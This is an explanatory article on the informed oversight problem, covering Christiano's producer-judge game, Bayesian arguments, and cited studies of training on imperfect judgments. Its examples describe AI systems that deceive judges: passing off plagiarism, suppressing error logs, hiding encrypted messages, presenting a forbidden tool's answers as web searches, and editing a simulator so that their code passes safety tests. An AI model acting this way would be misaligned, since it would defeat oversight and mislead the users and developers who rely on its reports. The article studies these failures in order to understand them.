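# Informed oversight: must a judge be more powerful than the AI system it judges?

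## What is the informed oversight problem?

Informed oversight means judging an AI system's work with access to everything the system knows about how good that work is. The informed oversight problem is how to give a judge that access. It matters because developers train AI systems on such judgments. If the judge overlooks a flaw, training doesn't discourage it and may well reward it. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem for a judge smarter than the system. This looks like an easy case, but even it turned out to lack a solution.

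The system is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives an input, such as a request for a short story, and produces an output. The training algorithm then receives a score for that output, called the reward, and adjusts the system's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the system gets good at earning reward. Whether it also gets good at what the developers wanted depends on how closely the reward matches their wishes.

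Even a simple numerical reward can be a poor measure of what a system's programmers want. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system that learns a video game with the game's score as its reward. If the system finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that interested the programmers. They add that the problem gets worse as systems become smarter, because smarter systems are better at finding loopholes.

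A story has no automatic score, so someone has to read it and decide what score to give it. Christiano had argued for building AI systems this way, with the aim of earning a thoughtful overseer's approval. Taylor and colleagues point out that this scheme assumes a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one.

### Christiano's game

The March 2016 version of the problem has two players. The producer, A, is the AI system in training. It receives an input x and returns an output y. The judge, B, may be a person, another AI system or some combination, and it returns a score B(x, y) between 0 and 1. Training pushes the producer toward outputs that score higher. The true value, U(x, y), is how good the output really is by the user's standards. Nobody can compute U directly, so training uses the judge's score, which is an estimate of U, as the reward.

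Two assumptions make the judge's task easier. The judge shares the user's interests, so it has no motive to score dishonestly, and it is more powerful and better informed than the producer.

The goal is only that the producer do its best by U, not that it find the best possible output. A weak producer that writes a weak story meets this standard if it could do no better and was not making something that merely looks good. Let E_A be the expected value the producer would calculate from what it knows. Training pulls the producer toward the output y with the largest E_A[B(x, y)], while the user wants the y with the largest E_A[U(x, y)]. The scoring works if the same y maximizes both.

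Scores can be wrong and still pass this test, because only errors that the producer can predict do damage. If the producer can't predict which stories the judge will overrate or underrate, aiming for a high score still amounts to aiming for a good story.

Most worries about supervising AI start from systems more capable than their supervisors. Christiano's assumptions rule this out, along with the possibility that the judge wants the wrong thing. Oversight can still fail, even though one would expect it to go as smoothly as a grandmaster commenting on a beginner's chess moves. *Informed oversight*, a March 2016 wiki entry on the forum LessWrong by Jessica Taylor (jessicat), the first author of MIRI's agenda, describes the problem as arising "even if the first agent is smarter than the second agent", where the first agent is the judge. A judge weaker than the producer would face the same problem,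 in addition to the difficulties of being weaker.

### The plagiarism example

Suppose a user asks the producer for a picture and cares a great deal that it is original. The producer takes an existing painting, changes the colors, moves a figure from left to right and hands over the result. The producer needed to look at only one painting, but the judge, who sees only the finished picture, has to rule out every painting the producer might have copied. A judge who knows far more about art and paints far better can still miss the copy, because being skilled does not mean knowing which existing painting to compare it with.

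Suppose that during training the judge gives the disguised copy 0.9 and the producer's own honest attempt 0.6, while the user would value the copy at 0.1 if they knew the facts. The training algorithm uses only the judge's scores, so it makes copying more common. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because a producer that happened to copy once early in training would be reinforced in the same way.

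In Taylor and colleagues' example, a system plagiarizes a novel and disguises the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss it, but a person with both books open side by side would easily spot it. The judge can therefore make the comparison and lacks only the title of the copied book, which the system knows. A judge with a large enough advantage in computing power could check every book without needing the title.

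The problem is not limited to copying. In one of jessicat's examples, the producer solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in some of the filled cells, and the user wants those cells to belong to a complete solution. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will not match the producer's cells, and finding one that does may be as hard as solving a new puzzle. The producer could show that its cells belong to a complete solution by revealing the rest of its grid. In another of jessicat's examples, the producer makes pictures of cats that may contain hidden messages. If the judge cannot tell which pictures are clean, it has to score them all alike, and the producer has no reason to leave the messages out.

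Researchers have since measured how hard machine plagiarism is to catch. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text forensics contest in which language models merged two to four scientific papers into each new article, and teams tried to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The best entry ran a separate search for every sentence of the suspect article. On average, its top ten candidates included about 85% of an article's sources, and its top hundred included 96%.

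A judge with an index of the literature can therefore do a good deal to detect plagiarism. But the contest was easier than the judge's task in Christiano's game, because every article was known to be plagiarized and the organizers had favored articles that kept recoverable traces of their sources. In the game, the judge has to decide whether there is any source to find.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, came closer to that task. They asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. In 24% of the documents, the experts found either an uncredited step-by-step match with an existing method or heavy, uncredited borrowing from a few earlier papers, and the source papers' authors confirmed these findings. The share is 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors.

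In an earlier evaluation of proposals from the same generation method, experts who had not been told to suspect copying rated the machine's proposals as more novel than human ones. The documents with the worst plagiarism scores had already passed an automated check, in which a language model searched a database of papers and compared the text with the closest matches. In the proposal generator, that check rejected only about 1% of candidates. Gupta and Pruthi did not train any model on the experts' scores, so their figures show how easily copying gets past a judge, but not how much more copying there would be if models were rewarded for getting past one.

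### Where the term comes from, and a neighboring one

Christiano wrote about the subject in a February 2016 post, "Adequate oversight", and introduced the game in the March post. In a note added later to the March post, Christiano wrote that the problem no longer seemed the most serious one. MIRI made informed oversight one of the eight topics in its research agenda, asking how developers can train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Christiano's game is about what the judge needs, while MIRI's question puts part of the burden on the producer, which should learn to be easy to judge.

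The term "scalable oversight" dates from the same year and is easy to confuse with informed oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, explains scalable oversight with a robot that cleans an office. The user's real standard is how happy they would be with the result after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the developers rely on easy-to-check signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well. Most of the paper's remedies aim to reduce the amount of inspection needed. One is to reveal the real reward on a small fraction of the robot's attempts, such as a random 10%, and let the system learn from these which easy-to-check signals to trust.

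Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which concerns feedback that takes too many resources to give often. Informed oversight concerns complex and potentially deceptive systems, and it remains a problem even when feedback is easy to give. A judge who spends a few hours in the office will find the mess under the rug, but a few hours studying the copied painting will reveal nothing, because the evidence is in another painting. The distinction is still a little blurry, since a judge with unlimited time could check all the other paintings. Hidden messages are a clearer example. Taylor and colleagues imagine a producer that encrypts a message and hides it in the picture's least significant bits, which should be random anyway. No amount of extra attention would help a judge who lacks the key.

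The term has since changed in meaning. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses it for arrangements in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, which then oversee systems stronger still. Expensive feedback is no longer the focus, and the judge is weaker than the system it oversees, the reverse of Christiano's starting point.

### Google DeepMind's definition and its limit

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a more recent definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They are concerned with misalignment, by which they mean a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. For example, a system might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. They argue that it would be enough to rule out misalignment if the overseers knew everything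 the system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed that output. Shah and colleagues call this the principle of informed oversight.

"Knew" here covers all the information the system contains, including habits it learned in training and could not put into words. The system counts as knowing a factor behind an output if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect that factor. Shah and colleagues compare this to a person's unconscious biases.

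Under this broad definition, questioning the system is not enough. Suppose the system proposes a plan with harmful side effects and the overseer asks what they are. The system may answer honestly, or it may hide them. If it hides them, the decision to do so appears in its internal processing, where an overseer who meets the definition would find it. Shah and colleagues consider the approach tractable in principle, because misalignment is a property of the system and one can look for it there. They leave open whether it will work in practice, and they think it possible that nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

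Shah and colleagues note that informed oversight, as they define it, does nothing about harm that the system did not know its output would cause. Their example is a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. An overseer with complete access to the system's knowledge would find no warning, because the system never worked out the danger. Christiano's goal has the same limit, since a producer that does its best by U can use only what it knows. Shah and colleagues class such accidents as mistakes and look to other remedies, such as deploying a system in stages and passing its actions through a separate safety check before anyone carries them out.

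## Why not reward only what works, or only what the judge understands?

The judge could avoid the problem in two obvious ways. It could ignore how the producer made an output and score only the results, since a plan that works is good even if nobody can follow it. Or it could give a low score to anything it can't follow, so that the producer isn't rewarded for outputs with hidden flaws. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, pressed Christiano on these ideas in a later online discussion.

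### Rewarding results

Christiano's example is a system that defends a computer network. The user wants protection from attacks, so the judge gives a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack took place. Training then favors any action that convinces the judge of this, including disabling the tools that would have revealed the attackers, which may be easier than stopping them. Similarly, a system meant to make its user rich could get a high reward by convincing the user that the money is there.

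The judge in this example scores only evidence of the result, and the producer can tamper with that evidence. Watching more closely may not help, because a judge who saw every bit crossing the network would still learn almost nothing if it couldn't tell harmless traffic from an attack.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this worry mathematically. It studies training in which a person compares two attempts at a task and picks one. The person sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to pick the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm, however, treats the choices as if the person had seen everything. It therefore maximizes how good the producer's behavior looks to the person on average, which can differ from how good it is.

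In one of their examples, an assistant first installs a graphics card driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card, worth 10 more. Say the CUDA installation fails half the time, and a failure loses the user 5 points. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which loses the user 1 more point. The judge reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried CUDA (a total of 1) and that it hid a failure (a total of −5), so the judge gives the average, −2. A failure shown in the log gets −4.

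| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last policy, although the middle one is better. The judge gives even odds to the correct explanation, so it is not especially gullible. Honest logging would earn more reward only if the judge were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated a case with these odds, the assistant learned to suppress errors.

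Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The learned policy makes the judge overestimate its value by more than the truly best policy would, so it looks better. In a second failure, overjustification, the producer gives up true value to stop the judge from underestimating its work. Suppose the assistant installs the programming language Python (1 point) and then tries to add a mathematics library (5 more), which again works half the time. A failure loses 1 point and always shows up in the log, while a success normally leaves no message. The assistant can prove its success with a long, detailed log, but this annoys the user and subtracts 1 point. If the judge sees only a 10% chance that a quiet log means success rather than no attempt, a quiet success worth 6 looks like 1.5. Installing quietly is worth 3 on average but looks like 0.75, while installing with the long log is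 worth 2.5 and looks like 2.5. Training therefore produces long logs. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers judges whose view is fully determined by what happened. If training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The model is idealized, because real people don't compute expected values, but they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also describe an unrealistic case in which appearance and value match, because a judge that knew exactly how the producer behaves and how the world responds could give correct feedback without seeing any results.

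One remedy is to build the judge's beliefs into the training algorithm. This recovered the best policy in three of four simulated tests where ordinary training went wrong. It failed in the fourth, the case from the table, because a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the judge's choices can't show that it cares about the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further, but it requires developers to know what the judge believes.

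Language models also learn to exploit what the judge doesn't see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions by searching for information, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended on success at the task, not on the method. The models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions before this training and on more than 99% afterwards. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. On 5% to 15% of questions, depending on the model, they used the tool and presented the answer as the result of an ordinary web search. The researchers planted the tool, so the experiment doesn't show how often such shortcuts occur in practice, but it does show that rewarding only results can teach models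 to take them.

### When the producer is very capable

A more capable producer can find more ways to make results look good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that at some point this becomes disastrous. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a huge blackout grows.

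Their theorem gives conditions under which a designer would need to supply an enormous amount of information to make such an objective safe:

- The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows how its environment works and fully maximizes the objective.
- How good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about how good any other outcome is. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes that are equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others.
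- What the designer wants is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

Under these conditions, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for the most attainable outcome (or group of outcomes) could bring it about. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Roughly, D is the number of bits needed to describe a safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one turns out to be attainable. Performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, refines this definition by measuring the damage against what would have happened with no agent at all.

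The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001 (counting half a standard deviation) and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a tiny fraction of the data developers use for training. Marklund and colleagues suggest far more extreme numbers for their coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The result also depends heavily on the independence condition. A person who learns that one blackout is bad can conclude that most other blackouts are bad too, and it is unclear how much of the result would hold if the agent could generalize this well.

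Marklund and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the result. Developers can limit the agent's capabilities, which under their assumptions can leave it both safe and useful, or they can keep updating the objective while the agent works. The theorem would therefore not cover a judge who revises its standards as outputs come in. But the judge has to notice a problem in time to revise them, and the agent in the power grid example has rewritten the simulator that would have shown the problem.

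Rewarding results can work well where the results that matter are concrete and can be measured quickly and easily. An AI system running a power plant might hack the electricity meter, or buy power and resell it instead of generating any, but a judge who also checks the fuel supply and the accounts has a good chance of noticing. Other results come too late to use as rewards. Christiano's example is an AI system that helps advance basic science which may one day improve cancer treatment. Training can't wait 40 years for a reward, so the judge has to predict the results, which requires understanding the output.

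### Rejecting what the judge can't follow

Dai proposed that the judge give a low score whenever it can't see why an action is good. The judge wouldn't need to put the reason into words, only to tell for itself that the action was good. This rule limits the producer to the judge's level, but Dai thought that acceptable because developers could later amplify the system, for example by combining many copies into something stronger. Dai also suggested having the producer explain its actions, although an explanation helps only as far as it reveals what the producer knows.

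Christiano's first reply was that the rule would rule out useful actions. Suppose a change to a network's settings reliably reduces break-ins, but finding out why is very hard. Christiano thinks it plausible that a good deal of intelligent behavior depends on regularities like this. Under Dai's rule, the producer would never make the change. A stronger judge might eventually understand it, but by then a stronger producer would have found other changes that work for reasons even harder to understand. The producer would also have no incentive to use knowledge the judge lacks. Christiano wants safe methods to remain competitive with those of less careful developers, and this one would fall behind.

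Christiano also doubted that a judge can apply the rule at all. Any action has some consequences that the judge understands and others that it doesn't, and the judge can't rule out that one of the others is bad. Nothing in the disguised painting from his plagiarism example, for instance, would puzzle the judge. Another participant in the discussion imagined a producer that searches for harmful plans that look good and come with an ordinary explanation. Dai answered that training should eliminate such a producer, because one that cared less about doing harm and more about its score would score higher. The participant replied that this holds in theory, but that in practice reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the highest-scoring system.

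The judge could instead treat every gap in its knowledge as suspicious, but this can also go wrong, as the CUDA example shows. Suppose the installation now succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4 and an openly logged attempt at −2.5, so training teaches the assistant to make attempts that lose 2.5 points on average. A judge who is only 10% sure rewards hiding the errors instead. Lang and colleagues show that when success is this unlikely, no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy.

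### "It worked before"

Dai asked why the judge couldn't just observe that an action works. If the change to the network's settings has a good track record, the judge can give it a high score without knowing how it works. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem, because the producer may know why an action only seems to work. For example, the change may have reduced reports of break-ins but not the break-ins themselves.

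Dai suspected that the judge's main handicap was memory, since the producer has learned from all of its training data while the judge starts fresh with each output. If so, developers could give the judge the same data. Christiano agreed that access to the data makes the problem look less hopeless. But a judge who studies the same data may still miss patterns that the producer learned from it.

Dai then questioned whether the standard was too high. He suggested that the judge could ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of it itself. It would sometimes approve actions with unforeseen bad consequences, but it would also make such mistakes when acting alone. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search, and powerful searches are dangerous for the same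 reason. But Christiano had also said that a judge sometimes has to trust an action because similar ones have worked before, and Dai pointed out that anyone who reasons this way can be fooled even without an AI. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several defenses, hit on one that happens to mislead the detector, and keep using it.

Dai is right that this is the same kind of mistake, but a training process is more likely than a person to make it. Suppose one possible defense in 10,000 fools the detector. A person who tries 20 defenses at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding one that does. A training process that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and if it scores higher than the honest defenses, training will reinforce it. A judge can therefore more safely trust the track record of a few of its own actions than that of the winner of a huge search.

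Christiano eventually attributed part of the disagreement to his having argued against two proposals at once. Rejecting everything the judge can't follow makes the system perform worse, and trusting results instead makes it less safe. A compromise doesn't remove this conflict, because any unexplained success the judge accepts could be fake. Informed oversight would remove it, because the judge could approve the change to the network's settings if the producer knew that it stopped break-ins, and reject it if the producer knew that it stopped only the reports of them.

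## Why is a smarter judge not automatically a good enough judge?

In "Adequate oversight", Christiano set out an argument that a better-informed judge has to be good enough. The argument is correct for ideal reasoners but fails for real ones, because a real producer can work out something about its own output that a far more powerful judge never works out.

### The argument

An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Suppose the producer and the judge are both ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior. The judge's evidence e_B is strictly finer than the producer's evidence e_A, meaning that it includes everything in e_A and something more.

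The score that the producer should expect for an output y follows in five steps:

1. The judge's score is its own best estimate of the true value, so B(y) = E_B[U(y) | e_B].
2. The producer doesn't know exactly what the judge has seen, but it can give each possibility a probability, P_A(e_B | e_A).
3. The score it expects is the average over these possibilities: E_A[B(y) | e_A] = Σ E_B[U(y) | e_B] · P_A(e_B | e_A), where the sum runs over everything the judge might have seen.
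4. The two share a prior, and e_B leaves out nothing that the producer knows. If the producer saw e_B, it would therefore make the same estimate as the judge. So the sum is the average of the estimates that the producer might make after seeing the judge's evidence.
5. An ideal reasoner's average future estimate equals its present one. Someone who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate would already have raised it. The sum is therefore E_A[U(y) | e_A], the producer's present estimate of the true value.

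The expected score equals the expected true value for every output, so the output that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This holds even though the producer chooses the output, because the judge has all the evidence that the choice depends on and so learns nothing new from it.

For example, suppose a server has a security hole and the producer can submit one of two patches. The targeted patch closes the hole completely if the server runs an old version of its software (a value of 1) and does nothing if it runs the new version (a value of 0). The general patch partly closes the hole on either version and is worth 0.6. The producer and the judge have both read a log that makes the old version 70% likely, so the producer values the targeted patch at 0.7. The judge has also seen a scan that identifies the server's version correctly 90% of the time.

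The producer can work out that the scan has a 66% chance of pointing to the old version, in which case the judge will value the targeted patch at about 0.95. If the scan points to the new version, which has a 34% chance, the judge will value that patch at about 0.21. The targeted patch therefore scores 0.7 on average. The general patch scores 0.6 whatever the scan shows, so the producer does best by submitting the targeted patch, which it believes is better. About a third of the time, the judge will think the general patch would have been the better choice, but the producer can't tell when.

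### When the two start from different beliefs

If the producer and the judge have different priors, the formula in step 3 still gives the expected score, but step 4 no longer follows, because the judge may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The producer then chooses as if it had a hybrid prior, combining its own beliefs about what the judge has seen with the judge's beliefs about what that evidence implies.

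Suppose that the judge, after reading the log, thinks the old version only 50% likely, while the producer still thinks it 70% likely. The score that the producer expects for the targeted patch now depends on how good the judge's scan is:

| Accuracy of the scan | Expected score, targeted patch | Expected score, general patch | Producer submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.50 | 0.60 | General patch |
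| 70% | 0.53 | 0.60 | General patch |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | Targeted patch |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 | Targeted patch |

The expected score moves from the judge's estimate (0.5) to the producer's (0.7) as the scan improves. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves the general result that one Bayesian expects new evidence to move another's average estimate toward their own, and better evidence to move it further. The theorem has conditions on how the priors and the evidence line up, but any case with only two possibilities, such as an old and a new version, meets them.

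With the 70% scan, the producer submits the general patch although it believes the targeted one is better. This falls short of Christiano's goal that the producer do what it estimates is truly best. The shortfall does little harm if the judge interprets evidence better than the producer, because the producer is then deferring to a better opinion.

### Knowing more is different from knowing everything

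Step 4 requires the judge to know everything the producer knows, and a judge can know far more than the producer without meeting this condition. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes the condition precise. In the game, an AI assistant and a person want the same thing, and the assistant can act at once, shut itself off or let the person decide. The assistant's observations are redundant if they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the person's observations reveal. When they are redundant, no policy does better than always letting the person decide, even if the person doesn't know the full situation. The result assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that asking carries no penalty.

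This can fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, the person wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained code for the job. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Old code on the new system loses 1 point, and new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5.

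If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns the pair 1 point on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Leaving every decision to the person is therefore a mistake, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. Giving the person somewhat better information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues show that it can make the best assistant defer less often, although it never reduces the pair's expected score.

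This kind of gap has a remedy in principle. If the assistant can report its entire observation, the person can safely make every decision. Likewise, developers could give the judge every log, image and file the producer has seen, which would make the judge's evidence finer in the sense the argument requires. But the producer also learns things by computing, and these are not in any file.

### Facts that come from computing

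*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program may be unsure what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, and the result of the toss is an empirical fact that no amount of thinking will reveal. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. The answer is a logical fact that follows from what one already knows, so one can learn it by calculation alone.

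An ideal Bayesian can't be unsure about logical facts. If one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first, and in standard logic every statement implies every true statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Christiano's argument therefore implicitly assumes that the producer and the judge have already done every possible calculation, so they can differ only in their priors and in what they have observed.

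Real reasoners work out only some of what follows from the information they have. Suppose that the producer, while writing the targeted patch, traces how the code handles one unusual input and finds that the hole stays open on either version of the software, so the patch is worthless. The judge has the code too, so it isn't missing any observation, but it hasn't traced that input. It still gives the patch about 0.95 or 0.21, depending on the scan. The producer now knows that the patch is worthless but still expects it to score 0.7 on average.

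The argument wrongly assumes that the judge has all of the producer's evidence. If the results of calculations count as evidence, the judge may have a thousand times as much as the producer and still lack the one result that matters. Step 4 then fails, so the formula in step 3 remains true but no longer gives the producer's estimate of the value. Even if the producer saw all of the judge's evidence, it would still disagree with the judge about the patch. The hybrid prior doesn't fix this, since it would have to treat the producer's discovery as irrelevant to how good the patch is. In the terms of jessicat's wiki entry, the score is no longer an efficient estimate relative to the producer, so the producer can predict the judge's errors.

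Part of the argument holds for a single reasoner that keeps thinking. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its current expectation of a quantity comes to approximately match what it expects its later expectation to be. This also holds when it considers only the cases in which it will later think the quantity is high. A judge that was the producer with more time to think would therefore come close to meeting Christiano's condition. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. The guarantee also doesn't cover a judge that is a different system, because that judge may spend its extra computing power on other questions and never reach the producer's result.

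### The producer chooses what the judge sees

If the producer and the judge had to assess an output that someone else picked at random, the judge's advantage would usually be decisive. Suppose there are a million possible outputs, and whether each one is good depends on a single fact about it. The producer has worked out this fact for 100 of them and the judge for 100,000. For a randomly picked output, the judge is a thousand times as likely to know the fact.

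But the producer will submit one of the 100 outputs it has examined. Unless the judge has examined the same ones, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't know the fact about the submitted output, while the producer certainly does. As jessicat puts it, while selecting the output the producer "may think thoughts" that the judge does not.

The judge can start trying to work out the missing fact once it sees the output, and often this will be enough. It isn't enough when the fact is easy to learn while making the output but hard to recover afterwards, such as which work a disguised copy was taken from.

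A judge can approve a harmful action because it lacks a single fact. In a model from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab for an item on a high shelf, and its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound. The grab is worth 430 to the operator on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't, because the stack will probably fall. The operator can't read the sensors and thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad bracket, so the grab seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator therefore allows the grab even when the robot can see that the bracket is bad.

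In Tong's model, the robot's proposals come from a fixed policy that doesn't depend on what the sensors show. The operator is therefore wrong in individual cases but right on average, because 30% of the proposals really are hazardous. If developers instead trained the robot on the operator's approval, training would do nothing to discourage hazardous grabs, because the operator approves safe and hazardous grabs alike. If the hazardous grabs were a little faster, and the operator liked speed, training would make them more common. Once they made up more than about 34% of proposals, the average value of approving everything would be negative, and at 50% it would be −205. The operator would still estimate it at +49 until someone noticed the change.

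Tong describes a solution in which the robot asks for a review only when it knows of a hazard, and the operator treats every request as a reason to step in. This works because the robot and the operator share a reward. If the robot's reward were the operator's approval, asking for a review would lower its reward.

A judge may know that producers have examined their outputs more closely than it has, and lower every score to compensate. But subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the ranking, so the producer still does best to submit the same output. To change the ranking, the judge would need to know which outputs deserve more suspicion, and it lacks that information.

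As with the disguised painting, the producer doesn't need to intend any of this. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system that is rewarded in training for making money and penalized when someone catches it trading on inside information. They suggest that such training might favor a system that honestly believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. In another of their scenarios, a system earns reward for every code change its developers deploy. It learns to write mediocre tests that its own code passes easily, and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. In both scenarios, what the judge overlooks shapes the system's behavior, whether or not the system could describe it.

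### Missed merits and missed flaws

The producer's extra knowledge can concern something good or something bad about an output, and the two have very different consequences. Suppose that the producer finds out that the general patch closes the hole completely and is worth 1, but the judge misses the argument for this. Compare this with the case in which the producer finds that the targeted patch doesn't work:

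| What the producer has worked out | True value, targeted | True value, general | Expected score, targeted | Expected score, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the judge doesn't know | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The general patch closes the hole completely | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The targeted patch doesn't work | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The true values are the producer's best estimates. The judge's scores are the same in every row, so the targeted patch always earns the most reward. In the second row the user gets a patch worth 0.7 instead of 1, and in the third row a worthless patch instead of one worth 0.6.

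If the judge sometimes underrates outputs but never overrates them, the loss is limited. The producer submits the output with the highest score, and that output is worth at least its score. The user therefore gets something at least as good as the best output that the judge can assess correctly, though the system may be able to produce something better. If the judge overrates some outputs, this guarantee disappears, because a worthless output can score higher than every honest one.

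The producer also gains by pointing out arguments for its output that the judge has missed, if it can explain them, and by keeping quiet about flaws the judge has missed. A commenter on jessicat's entry makes a similar point about its examples. The producer can easily justify a good partial Sudoku solution, but for a picture that might contain a hidden message, there may be a short proof that it is bad and no short proof that it is good. Most realistic outputs have arguments on both sides, so the commenter asks how to get the producer to supply the negative ones. Rewarding the producer for information doesn't solve this, because it also picks the output and would start picking outputs that give it a lot to reveal.

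### Why a powerful judge might still manage

Christiano still thought that a powerful overseer may be able to manage a weak agent in practice. The ideal argument assumes that the judge knows everything the producer knows, but training doesn't need this as long as the producer can't benefit from what the judge doesn't know.

In the patch example, suppose the judge has some chance of tracing the unusual input and finding the flaw, in which case the worthless patch scores 0. If the producer can't tell whether the judge will find the flaw, a one-in-seven chance lowers the worthless patch's expected score from 0.7 to 0.6, the same as the general patch's. With any higher chance, the general patch, which is the honest choice, has the higher expected score. A judge with a thousand times the producer's computing power could often have a much better than one-in-seven chance of finding the flaw.

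The worse the honest alternatives score, the more often the judge has to find the flaw. If the best honest patch scored only 0.2, the judge would have to find the flaw more than 71% of the time. These figures also assume that the producer can't predict which flaws the judge will find. If the judge traces only common inputs and the producer learns in training to write patches that fail on rare ones, the judge can miss the flaws in those patches even if it catches nearly every flaw in ordinary patches.

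## How strong must a judge be if it sees only the output?

How strong the judge must be depends on how hard it is to check the output alone. A judge far weaker than the producer can score outputs perfectly on some tasks, but on others even a judge with a trillion times the producer's computing power would fail.

### Tasks that a weak judge can score

Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks the producer to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, as Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. A judge running on an old phone could therefore score a producer that had every data center in the world. Completed Sudoku grids are also easy to score, because the judge only has to look for repeated digits. The producer may know much that the judge doesn't, such as how it found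 the primes, but none of it affects whether the answer is right.

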